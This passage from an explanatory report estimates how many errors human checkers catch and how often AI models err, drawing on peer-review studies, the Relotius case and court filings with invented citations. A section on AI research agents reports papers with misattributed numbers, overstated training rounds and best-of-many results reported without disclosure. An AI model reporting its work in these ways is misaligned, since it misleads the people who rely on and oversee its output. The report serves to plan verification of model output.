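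Changing the task may help reviewers more than a short course does. Cochrane reports that emailing reviewers a reminder to check the items on a reporting checklist had little or no effect. But when Chauvin et al. (2019) gave early-career researchers training and a tool that took them through such a checklist item by item, the researchers detected more inadequate reporting than the journals' usual reviewers did. The study combined the training with the tool, so it can't show which made the difference. *Der Spiegel*'s underlining, like the tool, takes checkers through the work item by item.

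### How far reviewers resemble fact-checkers

Peer reviewers judge whether a study's methods support its conclusions. Many of the errors planted in tests of peer reviewers are weaknesses such as a poor way of assigning patients to groups. Reviewers have to recognise these from training, because they have no document that gives the right answer. A fact-checker, by contrast, can check a claim that a merger took place in 2014 against the company's announcement.

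Reviewers are also not asked to rule on every statement. A report that covers three serious problems and ignores the rest can still be useful, but a fact-checker who did the same would not have finished the job. Reviewers are usually unpaid, and those at the *BMJ* knew that their reports would not decide whether a real paper was published. For all these reasons, 30% is probably too low an estimate of the errors that a paid checker would catch by going through a text line by line with the sources open.

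Some features of the test, however, made errors easier to find. The papers were much worse than those the *BMJ* normally sends out for review, so reviewers had many chances to become suspicious. Some searched for the papers, found the originals, realised that someone had tampered with the text and looked harder, but others who found the originals assumed that the papers must be good.

Reviewers' expectations about a result can also affect how many errors they find. EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a trial in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of the same paper. One version reported that a treatment had worked, and the other that it had made no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the version that reported no difference. Someone checking a model's draft may similarly be less thorough when it reaches the conclusion they expected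 or wanted.

### Natural errors can be much harder to see

Planted errors may be easier to find than natural ones. A tester may choose errors that stand out, while the author, and perhaps an editor, has already removed the conspicuous natural ones. But a tester can also plant subtler errors than most writers would make by accident. The few tests that use natural errors suggest that these can be very hard to see.

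Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues (2015), in *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report*, used a published heart study that contained 39 discrepancies, meaning pairs of statements that could not both be true. For example, the heart study reported that 18.1% of a group of 200 patients had a certain condition, which is impossible because it would mean 36.2 patients. It also reported that a measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539 but gave the change as −29.3.

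The researchers asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to examine the tables and figures for discrepancies. The readers found 4.7% of them on average. Of the readers, 62% found none, and 82% missed the most conspicuous discrepancy. Even those who had published research and spent at least the median time on the task found only 11.5%.

Half of the readers were students, and they typically spent 20 minutes on the paper, so the result is weak evidence of how a professional with a full day would do. More importantly, many readers didn't do what the researchers had asked. Only 30% said they looked for discrepancies in both of the paper's main tables, and many said they had been comparing the treatment groups or looking for conclusions. The 4.7% is therefore low both because many readers didn't check the tables for errors and because those who did often missed them. Asking people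 to look for errors evidently doesn't guarantee that they will check every number.

The total of 39 is also less certain than a count of planted errors would be. Cole and colleagues found 37 after a long analysis, and the readers then found two more. There may be others, in which case the readers caught less than 4.7%.

### Proofreading and reading from memory

Proofreaders, like fact-checkers, work through a text line by line. In *Proofreading in Young and Older Adults*, Shafto (2015) gave 48 volunteers passages of about 350 words, each with eight spelling errors, eight grammar errors and eight errors of meaning. The errors of meaning made a statement false or absurd. In one passage, Shafto swapped "smokers" and "nonsmokers". The volunteers had seven minutes per passage, which was ample time for that length.

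The volunteers found and corrected 76% of the spelling errors, 63% of the grammar errors and 39% of the errors of meaning. The last figure is the most relevant to fact-checking, because a wrong claim is normally grammatical and correctly spelled. The volunteers were not professional proofreaders, but they had an advantage that professionals lack, because they knew there were errors to find and about one word in 15 was wrong.

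Shafto also gave the volunteers passages with every error marked in bold italics. They corrected 83% of these errors, compared with 59% when they had to find the errors themselves. Most of the errors they left uncorrected in the unmarked passages were therefore ones they hadn't noticed.

In *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed*, a 2023 experiment, readers (211, inferred from the totals) underlined the mistakes in two texts with naturally occurring errors. They caught 54% of the errors overall but only 33% of the spelling errors, compared with 76% of the planted spelling errors in Shafto's study. The two studies used different texts and readers, so the gap can't be attributed to planting alone, but it is a reason not to assume that planted errors are representative. About 14% of the words that readers underlined in the 2023 experiment were not part of any error the researchers had identified.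 A reader who simply underlined more would get a misleadingly high catch rate in this kind of test.

Neither experiment required knowledge beyond the text, but a task described by the psychologist Lisa Fazio in *Why you stink at fact-checking* (2018) did. Readers went through stories sentence by sentence and decided whether each sentence contained an error, such as the claim that Saturn is the largest planet. They caught about 30% of the errors, although they should have been able to catch at least 70% given what they knew.

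So readers caught at most about 43% even of the errors they had the knowledge to recognise. The task ensured full coverage by making them decide on every sentence, but it had no step that made them compare the sentence with the facts. Opening a source adds that step, and it also helps with errors that the checker doesn't know enough to recognise.

### Checking claims against Wikipedia

FEVER is a set of 185,445 short claims that researchers created for training and testing fact-checking software. People checked each claim against a source, and Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018) describe in *FEVER* how they audited this work.

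Annotators first wrote claims based on sentences from Wikipedia. They then altered many of these, for example by negating them or replacing one name with another, which amounts to planting errors. In a separate stage, annotators labelled each claim as supported, refuted or lacking enough information, and selected the sentences that justified their label. They could see the introduction to the relevant Wikipedia page but not the sentence the claim was based on. The researchers advised them to spend no more than two to three minutes on each claim.

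The team then audited the labels in three ways:

- Expert annotators with no suggested time limit took 1% of the claims and searched all of Wikipedia for every sentence that could serve as evidence. The ordinary annotators had found 72.36% of these sentences, and 95.42% of the sentences they had selected were relevant.
- The researchers examined 227 finished examples themselves. They judged 91.2% to be correct in every respect, and found only four with the wrong label. In most of the others that were faulty, the label was right but the evidence was insufficient.
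- Five annotators independently labelled each of 7,506 claims. Their agreement was 0.68 on Fleiss' kappa, a counterpart of Cohen's kappa for more than two people.

The 72% is the share of evidence sentences that annotators found, not the share of wrong claims they caught. The lowest scores were mostly for claims such as "Akshay Kumar is an actor", for which one expert listed 34 evidence sentences, most of them about individual films. An annotator who found only one of those would still have chosen the right label. *The Fact Extraction and VERification (FEVER) Shared Task* (2018) attributes the incomplete evidence to a trade-off between how fast annotators worked and how much they found.

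The 227 examples come closer to giving a catch rate. About 23% of all claims in FEVER are labeled "refuted", which would be about 53 in a sample of that size. If all four wrong labels were on false claims that an annotator had accepted as true, the annotators would have caught about 53 of 57 false claims, or 93%. The rate would be higher if any of the four were mistakes of another kind. But the researchers could already see the answers they were judging, which makes it easier to agree.

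The results of the five-way comparison are worse. With FEVER's mix of labels, a kappa of 0.68 means that two annotators chose the same label about 80% of the time. When two annotators disagree, at least one is wrong, so at least one label in ten was wrong. Some of these disagreements would do no harm in practice. Wikipedia calls Shakira a Colombian singer, and one annotator might take this to refute the claim that she is Canadian, while another might want evidence that she doesn't hold both citizenships. A fact-checker would not approve the claim under either label.

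A catch rate of about 90% is thus plausible under FEVER's conditions, which were favourable. The claims averaged about nine words and each contained a single fact, and the annotators usually had the right page open from the start. Someone checking a model's report has to pick the claims out of long sentences and find the sources, as Klaus Falkenberg did with the sentence about coffee.

### Catch rates by task

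| Task | Study | Errors | Participants | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewing a medical paper | Schroter and colleagues | 9 major, planted, in each of 3 papers | 607 | 29–33% |
| Reviewing a medical paper | Godlee and colleagues | 8 planted | 221 | 25% |
| Reviewing a medical paper | Baxt and colleagues | 10 major, planted | 203 | About a third |
| Looking for contradictions in tables and figures | Cole and colleagues | 39 natural | 260 | 4.7% |
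| Underlining language errors | *Not all grammar errors are equally noticed* | Natural | 211 | 54% |
| Proofreading for errors of meaning | Shafto | 16 planted | 48 | 39% |
| Judging each sentence from memory | Fazio | Planted false facts | – | About 30% |
| Labelling short claims against Wikipedia | Thorne and colleagues | Altered claims | Team of 50, including claim writers | About 90%, estimated |

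A planner can reasonably assume that a qualified person who reads a whole document and comments on what seems wrong will catch 25% to 35% of the errors. That figure already accounts for errors missed because the reader didn't check the passages containing them. The rate could be much lower for errors in tables that occurred naturally rather than being planted, as in the heart study.

For a checker who must rule on every claim with the source open, a defensible estimate is that they catch 40% to 90% of the wrong claims. The lower end is roughly the rate at which people caught errors of meaning, or errors in facts they already knew, without opening a source. The upper end comes from FEVER, where the claims were short and the evidence was close at hand. No test has measured a professional doing this job on a long text, so a single middle figure, such as 70%, is an assumption. At these rates,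 a checker who covers every claim in a text with 10 wrong ones will miss between one and six of them, and those will remain even if every flagged error leads to a sound correction.

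## Which errors checkers miss, and which of them AI models make

A checker can be good at catching one kind of error and poor at catching another, just as the *BMJ*'s reviewers spotted biased randomisation far more often than the other planted flaws. For a verification layer, it helps to sort errors by what a checker has to do to see them:

- A wrong name, date or figure. The checker looks it up in a reference work or an official record.
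- A real source that doesn't say what the text claims. The checker has to open the source and read the relevant passage.
- A true statement that misleads through context or omission. The checker has to find out what the writer left out.
- A falsehood that many sources repeat. The checker has to trace it to original data, as Klaus Falkenberg did with the sentence about coffee.
- An invention that only the author could confirm, such as a private conversation. The checker has to reach somebody who was there or obtain a recording.

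In *Wissenschaftsjournalismus und fact checking*, Schäfer (2011) describes his work as a science checker at *Der Spiegel* as comparing the statement in the article with the one in the source. He has no laboratory in which to repeat the experiment. If the source is sound, this comparison reveals wrong figures and misused sources. It doesn't reveal falsehoods in the source itself, and it can't be used when there is no source. A misleading statement may also pass because it matches its source.

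Schäfer also says that checkers can't research every claim equally deeply, so they use their sense of what is plausible to decide which claims to research more closely. They don't need to check repeatedly that Mount Everest is the highest mountain, but they do need a recent source for its height, because two figures, 8,848 and 8,844 metres, were in circulation when Schäfer wrote. The method depends on checkers acting on their doubts even when the author is a colleague they admire, and checkers at Schäfer's own magazine once failed to do this for years.

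### What the checkers missed in the Relotius case

In December 2018, *Der Spiegel* revealed that its reporter Claas Relotius had invented people, scenes and conversations. He wrote or contributed to about 60 pieces for the magazine and its website, and won around 40 prizes. A three-person commission investigated how the fabrications got past one of the world's largest checking departments, and published its findings in Der Spiegel's *Der Fall Relotius* (2019). Relotius declined to speak to the commission. The report is harsh about the magazine, even though two of the three members held senior posts there.

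Some of Relotius's material was impossible to verify from a desk. He wrote reportage, long narrative stories built from scenes and characters, and many of them took place far from Germany. When a statement could not be verified or contradicted other evidence, he said he had seen it himself or had read it in files on location. The magazine's rules also required less checking of reportage than of news, particularly for descriptions of places and social settings.

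Other errors were easy for anyone to find. In 2015 Relotius wrote about Kathryn Rawlins, an Englishwoman who had used a First World War grenade as a vase for many years. The core of the story was true, and he had emailed her and briefly spoken to her by phone. But he had evidently copied many details from British newspapers, choosing the most dramatic version of each. Rawlins later told the magazine that his article contained the same mistakes as theirs, above all the claim that the grenade was still live when she called the police. A checker who only counted how many newspapers reported that claim could have confirmed it several times. A reader who worked as an editor for specialist magazines found errors in the article with a simple Google search.

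Relotius and the freelance reporter Juan Moreno wrote a 2018 story about a militia on the Mexican border. Relotius's part also had checkable errors throughout. Moreno became suspicious, spent a night searching American media, and found that a man Relotius called Chris Jaeger appeared in *The New York Times* as Chris Maloof.

After the scandal, the department rechecked everything Relotius had written and found that the checker responsible had made glaring mistakes, which the softer rules for reportage didn't excuse. Many factual errors had slipped through, and the commission thought that if the magazine had seen them together, it might have judged his work differently. The department's managers concluded that very careful checking could have exposed his inventions, but only if the checkers had started out sceptical of what he told them. That is easier to say in hindsight, but the Rawlins and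 Maloof examples make it credible.

The department's division of work made things worse. Its other checkers specialised by subject, but a single checker with one half-time colleague handled all the reportage from Relotius's section, whatever its setting or subject. Other checkers noticed that this checker seldom asked them for help, and that the manuscripts he checked came back "white", with hardly any corrections. The department could make more than a thousand changes to an issue, so this should have prompted someone to recheck a few of those manuscripts.

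### Trust in the author and three clear warnings

Relotius steered his checker towards trivial problems. He would ask for a second look at one detail he said he was unsure about, and add that another didn't need checking because he had it from the local police. He was modest and popular, and told colleagues early on about his research and its setbacks. Klaus Brinkbäumer, then the editor-in-chief, remembered having doubts about two of the texts, but each time he found the same doubt expressed in the text, which reassured him.

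*Der Spiegel*'s commission identified three clear warnings, each of which could in theory have stopped Relotius. The first came in 2015, when the reader who had checked the grenade story sent an email. The editor-in-chief's office forwarded it to Relotius and the head of the section, but nobody replied to the reader or asked the checkers to look into it.

In 2017, a team from the magazine's television company went to Iraq and found a boy from a Relotius story about two brothers whom Islamic State had used for suicide attacks. His name and prison differed from those in the story, and he apparently wasn't the other boy's brother. Relotius explained the discrepancies away, and the team dropped the matter, partly because they assumed that the checkers had verified the story. A checking stage can therefore make other people less careful, even when it fails to catch errors.

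Moreno gave the third warning. He says he emailed his evidence to the checker two days before the militia story appeared and asked him to keep it confidential. The checker answered that he was responsible only for normal verification and otherwise had to believe the author. When Moreno sent the head of the section a longer list of evidence, the managers passed it to Relotius and asked for a written reply, which gave him time to prepare new lies. Two weeks after Moreno first warned the section, the magazine printed a cover story with passages by Relotius purportedly from Kiribati, a Pacific country he had never visited.

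Moreno travelled to Arizona and filmed two of the supposed militiamen saying that they had never met Relotius. Relotius responded with an email he had doctored. To show how easy it was to fake an email, Moreno had a friend open an account with a nearly identical address and write to the magazine from it. Managers settled the matter when they opened Relotius's work account and found the original email.

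A checker who asks an author for proof may therefore receive more fabrications. Evidence is worth much more if the checker gets it directly from the person or document concerned. The commission recommended choosing one story at random each week and asking its author for notes, photographs, recordings and contact details, so that a reporter like Relotius would know he would eventually be caught.

### True details that mislead

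The commission also found stories by other writers that were misleading but not invented. One reporter described a long search for a German known as Tatunca, who was said to live in the jungle as the chief of an indigenous group. The story ended with a chance meeting in a shopping centre. The reporter had already met Tatunca by chance before the search began. Both meetings took place, but he left out the first because including it would have undermined the story of a search.

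In another article, the novelist Martin Walser hears a rumour that he has not won the Nobel Prize, and his face turns to marble. The next paragraph opens with the news that Elfriede Jelinek has won. Walser complained that he had learned of her prize well after the interview. The writer replied that the first paragraph described only Walser's reaction to the rumour, and that nothing in the text was false. This was technically correct, but even Walser, who had been there, had understood the passage differently.

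A checker who underlines every statement and compares each one with a source could pass both articles. Some of the magazine's checkers told the commission that writers sometimes left out facts that didn't fit the direction of a story. To notice such an omission, a checker needs to read more of the source than the writer used. A person who sees only a model's summary, or the sentences it quoted, can't tell what the model left out.

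### Citations that don't support the claim

Since the 1980s, medical researchers have measured how often a cited source fails to support a claim. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine* (Baethge and Jergas, 2025) combined 46 studies covering about 32,000 citations. It estimates that 16.9% of citations are wrong in some way (95% confidence interval 14.1% to 20.0%).

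| Kind of error | What it means | Example | Share of citations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major | The source seriously conflicts with the claim or doesn't support it at all | A claim about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome, citing sources that never mention the syndrome | 8.0% |
| Minor | A factual slip that doesn't overturn the claim | "42 patients", where the source had 42 abscesses in 40 patients | 7.8% |
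| Secondary | The source is itself only citing the original | Citing a review article for a figure from someone else's study | 5.3% |

The three shares add up to more than 16.9% because different sets of studies measured them. The studies varied widely, and a new one could plausibly find a total between 5% and 46%.

An earlier version of the review, *Quotation accuracy in medical journal articles* (Jergas and Baethge, 2015), put the total at 25.4%, with 11.9% major and 11.5% minor errors. The update's total of 16.9% is lower because it was calculated differently. Many of the studies had counted the items in a reference list, although a paper may cite the same item several times. The update estimated the number of citations for those studies, which reduced the error rate. Recalculated in the same way, the earlier review gives 17.0%, and the update found no trend over time, so the lower figure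 doesn't mean that authors have become more careful. Studies that needed no such estimate had an average error rate of 21.5%, so 16.9% may be too low.

At an error rate of 16.9%, a paper with 40 citations would contain about seven faulty ones, three of them major. Most of the studies examined peer-reviewed articles, so these errors had typically survived review. They are usually not hard to recognise. In the seven studies that reported how often their raters agreed, the average kappa was 0.73, and Baethge and Jergas say that comparing a citation with its source is often straightforward. Reviewers and editors most likely miss these errors because they seldom open the sources.

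In the abscess example, a hurried checker who searches the source for "42" will find it and may mark the claim correct without noticing what was being counted.

### What models get wrong in news answers and summaries

Human authors evidently misreport their sources quite often, so an error rate for model-written text shouldn't be compared with zero. The available measurements cover different tasks and count different things as errors.

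For EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study by the European Broadcasting Union, journalists from 22 public broadcasters assessed answers to questions about the news. The answers came from ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity, in 14 languages. AIB's *AI assistants misrepresent news content, says major study* gives the main results:

- 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem of any kind.
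- 31% had serious sourcing problems, meaning that attributions were missing, misleading or wrong.
- 20% had major problems of accuracy, such as invented details or outdated information.
- Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, largely because of poor sourcing.

The often-headlined 45% includes answers whose only fault was a missing source. The 20% is closer to what a fact-checker would call an error, but it is a share of answers, not of claims. If each answer contains ten claims and each inaccurate answer has one major error, 2% of incoming claims have a major error. The ten claims per answer and the one error per inaccurate answer are both guesses. With three errors per inaccurate answer, the rate would be 6%.

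These results are more than a year old, and the assistants were already improving. The EBU and BBC report that the share of answers with significant problems fell from 51% to 37% in the part of the study that repeated an earlier BBC test. The broadcasters' companion guide lists the faults they found, including invented links, unverifiable sourcing claims and an over-confident tone. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* compared eight AI search engines and described all of them as bad at citing news.

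Models now seem to do fairly well with falsehoods that are already widespread. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites. NPR and NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse. But false stories from foreign governments attract fact-checkers, so a chatbot that searches the web may find a correction. The claim about coffee was repeated 29 times in *Der Spiegel*'s archive with no correction, and doing well on propaganda doesn't show that a model would get it right.

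Summarizing is a simpler test because the model is given the source. The software company Vectara ranks models by how often their summaries contain something the source doesn't support. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports Vectara's figures for 22 October 2026. The newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had error rates of 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models weren't reliably better. Google's Gemini 4 Argon had a rate of 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, and OpenAI's GPT-4.1, from April 2025, had 5.6%. Hobbs and Hinson work for a company that makes fact-checking software, so they benefit if the problem looks serious, but Vectara made the measurements.

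An organisation therefore can't assume that a newer model will lower its incoming error rate, even though newer models are much more capable in other ways. It would have to measure the rate on its own kind of text.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

AI models now also run experiments and write up the results. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) examined papers from a test in which nine AI research agents each tackled 15 open scientific problems. Each agent was a model that could run programs and work through a long task by itself. The organisers kept every file the agents produced, so the researchers could trace the numbers in a paper to the experiments behind them.

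They selected 256 numbers from 18 papers and labelled each by hand. Of these, 45 turned out to be settings or extraction errors and not results. Of the remaining 211, 158 were traceable, meaning that the files gave that value for the quantity the paper described. Another 47 were misattributed. The value was in the files, but it belonged to a different experiment, measure, run or dataset. For example:

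- One paper gave 0.045 as the error of its proposed method. In the files, that number was a standard deviation from a different run.
- Another reported a score of 0.9992 for its new method, but the score belonged to the baseline method it was competing with.
- A third gave 1.57 as the factor by which the number of operations increased. The only match was a line recording that a step had taken 1.57 seconds.

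Only six numbers were missing from the files altogether. Even those may not have been invented, since an agent could have calculated a value without saving it, or taken it from earlier literature. After adjusting for how they chose the sample, Alfaqeeh and colleagues estimate that 81% of unsupported numbers were misattributed.

The share of all numbers that were misattributed is less certain. It was 22% in the sample, but the researchers had deliberately included a high proportion of numbers that their software had already traced. Their adjusted figures suggest that 69% to 77% of all numbers were traceable, which implies that roughly a fifth to a quarter were misattributed.

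The labels look reliable, since a second person independently labelled 48 of the numbers and agreed with the first on 94%. But the sample covers only 18 papers from one test, and the agents differed greatly. An AI judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, passed 21 of the 135 papers on research integrity. Of these, 11 were by an agent using GPT-6 Astra itself, six by one using GPT-5.6 Sol, four by one using Claude Opus 5.5, and none by the other six agents. A judge might favour its own maker's models, so the researchers had Claude Opus 5.5 regrade 30 of the papers. It passed 12, compared with GPT-6 Astra's six, but also rated the papers by OpenAI's agents as the cleanest.

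The descriptions of the work had similar faults. One paper reported 400 rounds of training where the logs recorded 320, and another reported ten repetitions of an experiment that the agent had run nine times. Papers failed 52% of the judge's checks on whether the text matched the agent's code, but only 1% of the checks for results written directly into the code. They also failed 32% of the checks on whether they disclosed what the experiment had held constant. Alfaqeeh and colleagues describe a separate 2026 study in which agents ran many nearly identical experiments, reported the best result for each dataset, and mentioned this only in passing or not at all.

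The most important result for checkers is that looking for a number in the files is almost useless, since that test accepted 87% to 95% of the unsupported numbers. A matching number can refer to something else, as "42" might in a medical paper, so the checker has to establish that the value belongs to the thing the sentence is about.

### Fluent wording and missing notes

Careless human writers often leave visible signs, such as a misspelled name or two totals that don't match, which lead the checker to look harder at the rest. A language model spells and punctuates just as well when it is wrong, so checkers who look closely only where something seems odd will tend to miss its errors.

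Hobbs and Hinson argue that well-organised prose used to be a sign that somebody had done the work, and that models now produce such prose without it. In their own example, a model drafted a message crediting a lawyer with winning an appeal that he had only written about. The sentence read naturally, and the company sent the message without checking it. This is a single anecdote, and none of these studies measured how many more errors a checker misses when the text reads well.

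The Relotius case supports the argument. Ullrich Fichtner, who had brought him to the magazine, wrote that an editor who receives a text like one of Relotius's is pleased with it and judges its drama and language, not whether it is all true. A model writes smoothly by default, without the effort Relotius needed to make his inventions read well.

A checker who doubts a reporter's sentence can ask for notes or a recording. A model that answers from its training has neither, because it did no reporting and keeps no record of which documents a statement came from. Asking it for a source only produces more text to check. Human authors can also answer a question with an invention, as Relotius did with his doctored email, but in his case the managers could find the original.

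Agents that work with files are a partial exception. Their logs and results can be better evidence than a reporter's notes, because a program records them automatically. If an organisation keeps only the finished report, its checkers can't tell a misattributed number from an invented one.

### Invented references are quick to expose

Invented references are among the best-known failures of language models, and lawyers have repeatedly submitted them to courts. They are also some of the easiest errors to find if someone checks. Searching for the title or opening the link usually shows within a minute or two whether the document exists. This takes no expertise, and two checkers will rarely disagree about the result. A failed search doesn't quite prove that the reference was invented, since the model may have garbled the title of a real document, but checkers can't accept the claim until someone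 finds that document.

A real reference attached to the wrong claim takes longer to detect than an invented one. A search finds the reference, the link works, and the title may be what a reader would expect. An organisation that checks only whether references exist will remove the most embarrassing errors but miss this kind. If its models stop inventing references, its checkers may become less careful, because every reference they look up will turn out to be real.

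### Matching errors to checks

The table compares how easily checkers notice each kind of error with how often models make it. The second column is a judgment based on the evidence above, since nobody has measured one group of checkers on all these kinds of error.

| Error | How easily a checker sees it | How often models make it | Check that exposes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong name, date or figure | Easily, once they look it up | Major accuracy problems of all kinds in 20% of news answers (AIB) | Compare with a reference work or official record |
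| Invented reference | Very easily, once they look it up | No separate rate; part of the 31% of news answers with serious sourcing problems (AIB) | Search for the title or open the link |
| Real source that doesn't support the claim | Only by reading the source | Unsupported content in summaries at rates of 6.5–19.2% for the newest models (Hobbs and Hinson) | Read the passage and compare its meaning |
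| Misattributed number | Hard, because the number really is in the source | Roughly a fifth to a quarter of numbers in agents' papers, estimated from Alfaqeeh and colleagues | Confirm what the number measures, for which group and in which run |
| True but misleading statement | Hard, because each statement passes | No overall rate; agents failed 32% of checks on disclosing what they held constant (Alfaqeeh and colleagues) | Read the whole source and ask what is missing |
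| Widely repeated falsehood | Hard, because a search seems to confirm it | Chatbots mostly rejected known propaganda (Huo); no rate for obscure falsehoods | Trace the claim to original data |
| Invention only the author could confirm | Almost impossible from a desk | No rate | Contact the people described, or cut the statement |

The mix of errors can change a checker's overall catch rate even if the checker's skill stays the same. Suppose, for illustration, that someone catches 90% of wrong details and 30% of claims that misuse a real source. In a text with eight wrong details and two misused sources, they will catch 7.8 of the ten errors on average. With two wrong details and eight misused sources, they will catch 4.2. The agents' papers are closer to the second text, with 47 misattributed numbers and only six that were missing from the files. A checker who reliably catches wrong names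 and dates in human writing may therefore do much worse on a model's report.

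## How much to check and how long to spend on each claim

Errors survive when nobody checks a wrong claim or when a checker passes it. When coverage is low, unchecked claims account for more of them. For example, a checker who covers 40% of the claims in a text and catches 90% of the wrong ones among them would remove 36% of all the errors. Catching every wrong claim at the same coverage would raise that to 40%, while doubling the coverage at the same catch rate would raise it to 72%.

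Checking twice as many claims in the same working day halves the time for each one, and a hurried checker may miss more errors. The right balance depends on how much the share of errors caught falls as checkers speed up.

### Long features and short news

The journalist Brooke Borel and her team collected more than 300 survey responses and held more than 90 interviews for *The State of Fact-Checking in Science Journalism*, a 2018 report from the Knight Science Journalism Program at MIT. They covered nearly 80 English-language publications. About a third of the publications employed independent fact-checkers, about 15% relied on copy editors to check facts, and about a third had no formal procedure.

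Digital publications were just as likely as print ones to use formal fact-checking, but publications were more willing to pay for a thorough check of a long narrative feature than of a short news item. Checkers' pay varied widely, averaging about $30 an hour among participants.

The MIT report recommends that outlets that can't check everything start with their long features, which is a sensible use of a small budget. But organisations often use language models to produce a lot of short text quickly, and newsrooms check that kind of text least. Even *Der Spiegel*, with its large fact-checking department, checks only some of its online stories.

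Counting every claim that a colleague has read can also overstate coverage. In a 2005 survey cited in Netzwerk Recherche's conference proceedings, 66% of German journalists said a colleague always or almost always read or approved their work before publication. Yet journalists spent an average of just under an hour a day on reading colleagues' work, editing and criticism combined. A coverage figure should therefore count only claims that somebody compared with a source.

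### What people check when nobody supervises them

*Why and How People Check Generative AI Output for Mistakes* (Kelley, Feldmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a May 2025 survey of 1,503 American adults. It included an open question about whether, why and how people checked the results they got from AI. Of the 890 usable answers, 75% described checking at least sometimes and 24% rarely or never. Only 13% said "always".

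These figures are shares of people, not of claims. Someone who checks "sometimes" might look up one answer in fifty. People also tend to overstate their diligence in surveys, and this survey is old enough that habits may have changed. It covers the general public, not staff whose job is to check, so it mainly shows what people do with AI output when nobody requires them to check it.

The reasons people gave for checking or not checking are more useful for planning. About 11% said they checked when a result looked suspicious or absurd, or contradicted something they already knew. Kelley and colleagues warn that if the output contains only errors that are hard to spot, a reader with this habit never starts checking. Some respondents had checked at first but stopped as they came to trust the results. One explained, "I'm using AI to be quick and that's an extra step."

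Another respondent said their company required them to check every response, and that they would use a second tool to check those that "seem suspect". A one-line answer is weak evidence, but this employee appears to check only the responses that look odd. If so, a manager who knew only the company's rule would overestimate how many responses are checked.

### Invented cases in court filings

Court filings are the best-documented example of claims going unchecked. Invented references are quick to expose, so when an invented case reaches a judge, it is probably because nobody looked it up, rather than because someone did and made a mistake.

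The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, a personal injury claim against an airline. The claimant's lawyers had limited access to federal decisions through their research subscription, so they used ChatGPT instead. Their filing cited at least six decisions that didn't exist. When the other side and the court challenged these, the lawyers submitted what they said were copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also generated. In June 2023, a New York federal judge fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000, according to *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database kept by the legal researcher Damien Charlotin.

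The database had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to Robert (2026), in *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*. The number of new cases fell during the year:

| 2026 | New cases |
|---|---|
| January to March | 462 |
| April to June | 435 |
| July to September | 376 |
| October to 23 November | 117 |

At the same pace, the last quarter would end with about 200 cases. That estimate may be too low, because Charlotin sometimes learns of decisions late, but the earlier quarters also show a decline.

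Robert reports that Charlotin largely credits better models and tools. A drop in AI use is an unlikely explanation. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) cites a survey in which 96% of law firms' summer trainees said they used AI at work, up from 80% a year earlier. However, the survey doesn't cover people representing themselves in court, who Hicks says were responsible for most of the cases.

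If the decline came from better models making fewer errors, filers may be checking no more than before. They would then still miss errors in which the model cites a real decision but describes it wrongly. Social Science Space's *a status check on hallucinated case law incidents* (2026), which reviewed cases up to mid-December 2025, found that invented citations were the most frequent type of error, but that misrepresented precedents and false quotations were also frequent.

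The 2,334 cases in Charlotin's database can't be turned into an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people prepared with AI. The database covers cases in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few in which AI use was alleged but not confirmed. Charlotin doesn't consider hallucinations a major problem and says there aren't "that many cases, all things considered". The count is certainly small compared with the number of documents that courts receive, but, like a newspaper's corrections page, it leaves out everything that nobody noticed.

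Courts are also unusually good at exposing errors, because the opposing side has a reason to look for them and access to the same law reports. Invented references still reach judges, so they are probably even more likely to go unnoticed in something like a company's internal market report, where nobody gains by finding them.

### How far a spot check goes

In another American case, *Wadsworth v. Walmart*, a court sanctioned three lawyers after eight of the nine citations produced by their firm's AI tool were found to be fictitious, as Hobbs and Hinson report. Looking up one of the nine at random would have had an 89% chance of exposing the problem, and looking up any two would have been certain to expose it.

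A spot check is much less likely to find an error when errors are rare. If two claims in a text of 100 are wrong, a perfect checker who picks ten at random has only a 19% chance of finding at least one of them. Spot checks are therefore a quick way to reject very bad drafts before anyone spends a day on them, but they can't show that a reasonably good draft is free of errors.

### Legal duties to have a person check

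The US Court of Appeals for the Tenth Circuit has adopted a rule on filings prepared with generative AI. Lawyers and people representing themselves must certify that a human has verified all cited authorities and quotations (Henderson, 2026, *10th Circuit addresses AI hallucinations with new human fact-check rule*). The court published the final rule on 20 November 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the court's *FRAP and Local Rules* page.

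The September proposal would require a person to verify that every authority exists, that quotations are accurate, and that both the citations and the legal analysis are reliable, according to *У США юристів можуть зобов'язати перевіряти всі судові документи* (InternetUA, 2026), a Ukrainian news site's summary of a Reuters report. The court's clerk, Chris Wolpert, told Reuters that lawyers already had to check their filings, but that the court kept seeing AI-generated material that they hadn't checked.

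The rule adds a signature and some penalties to a duty lawyers already had. According to Henderson, the court can strike out the document, treat the affected argument as waived, decide or dismiss the appeal, or impose fines and some of the other side's legal costs. The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, considered a similar certificate stating that all AI-generated text had been "reviewed for accuracy and approved by a human", as quoted by the legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy. The Fifth Circuit dropped the plan in 2024 after lawyers objected that the existing rules were enough.

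Other courts have chosen slightly different words:

- A federal judge in Colorado requires that a person has reviewed any AI-drafted language for accuracy, even if somebody edited it later, and that all citations refer to real cases. The reviewer can be "the filer or another human", according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado's *NYW Standing Order Regarding AI Certification*.
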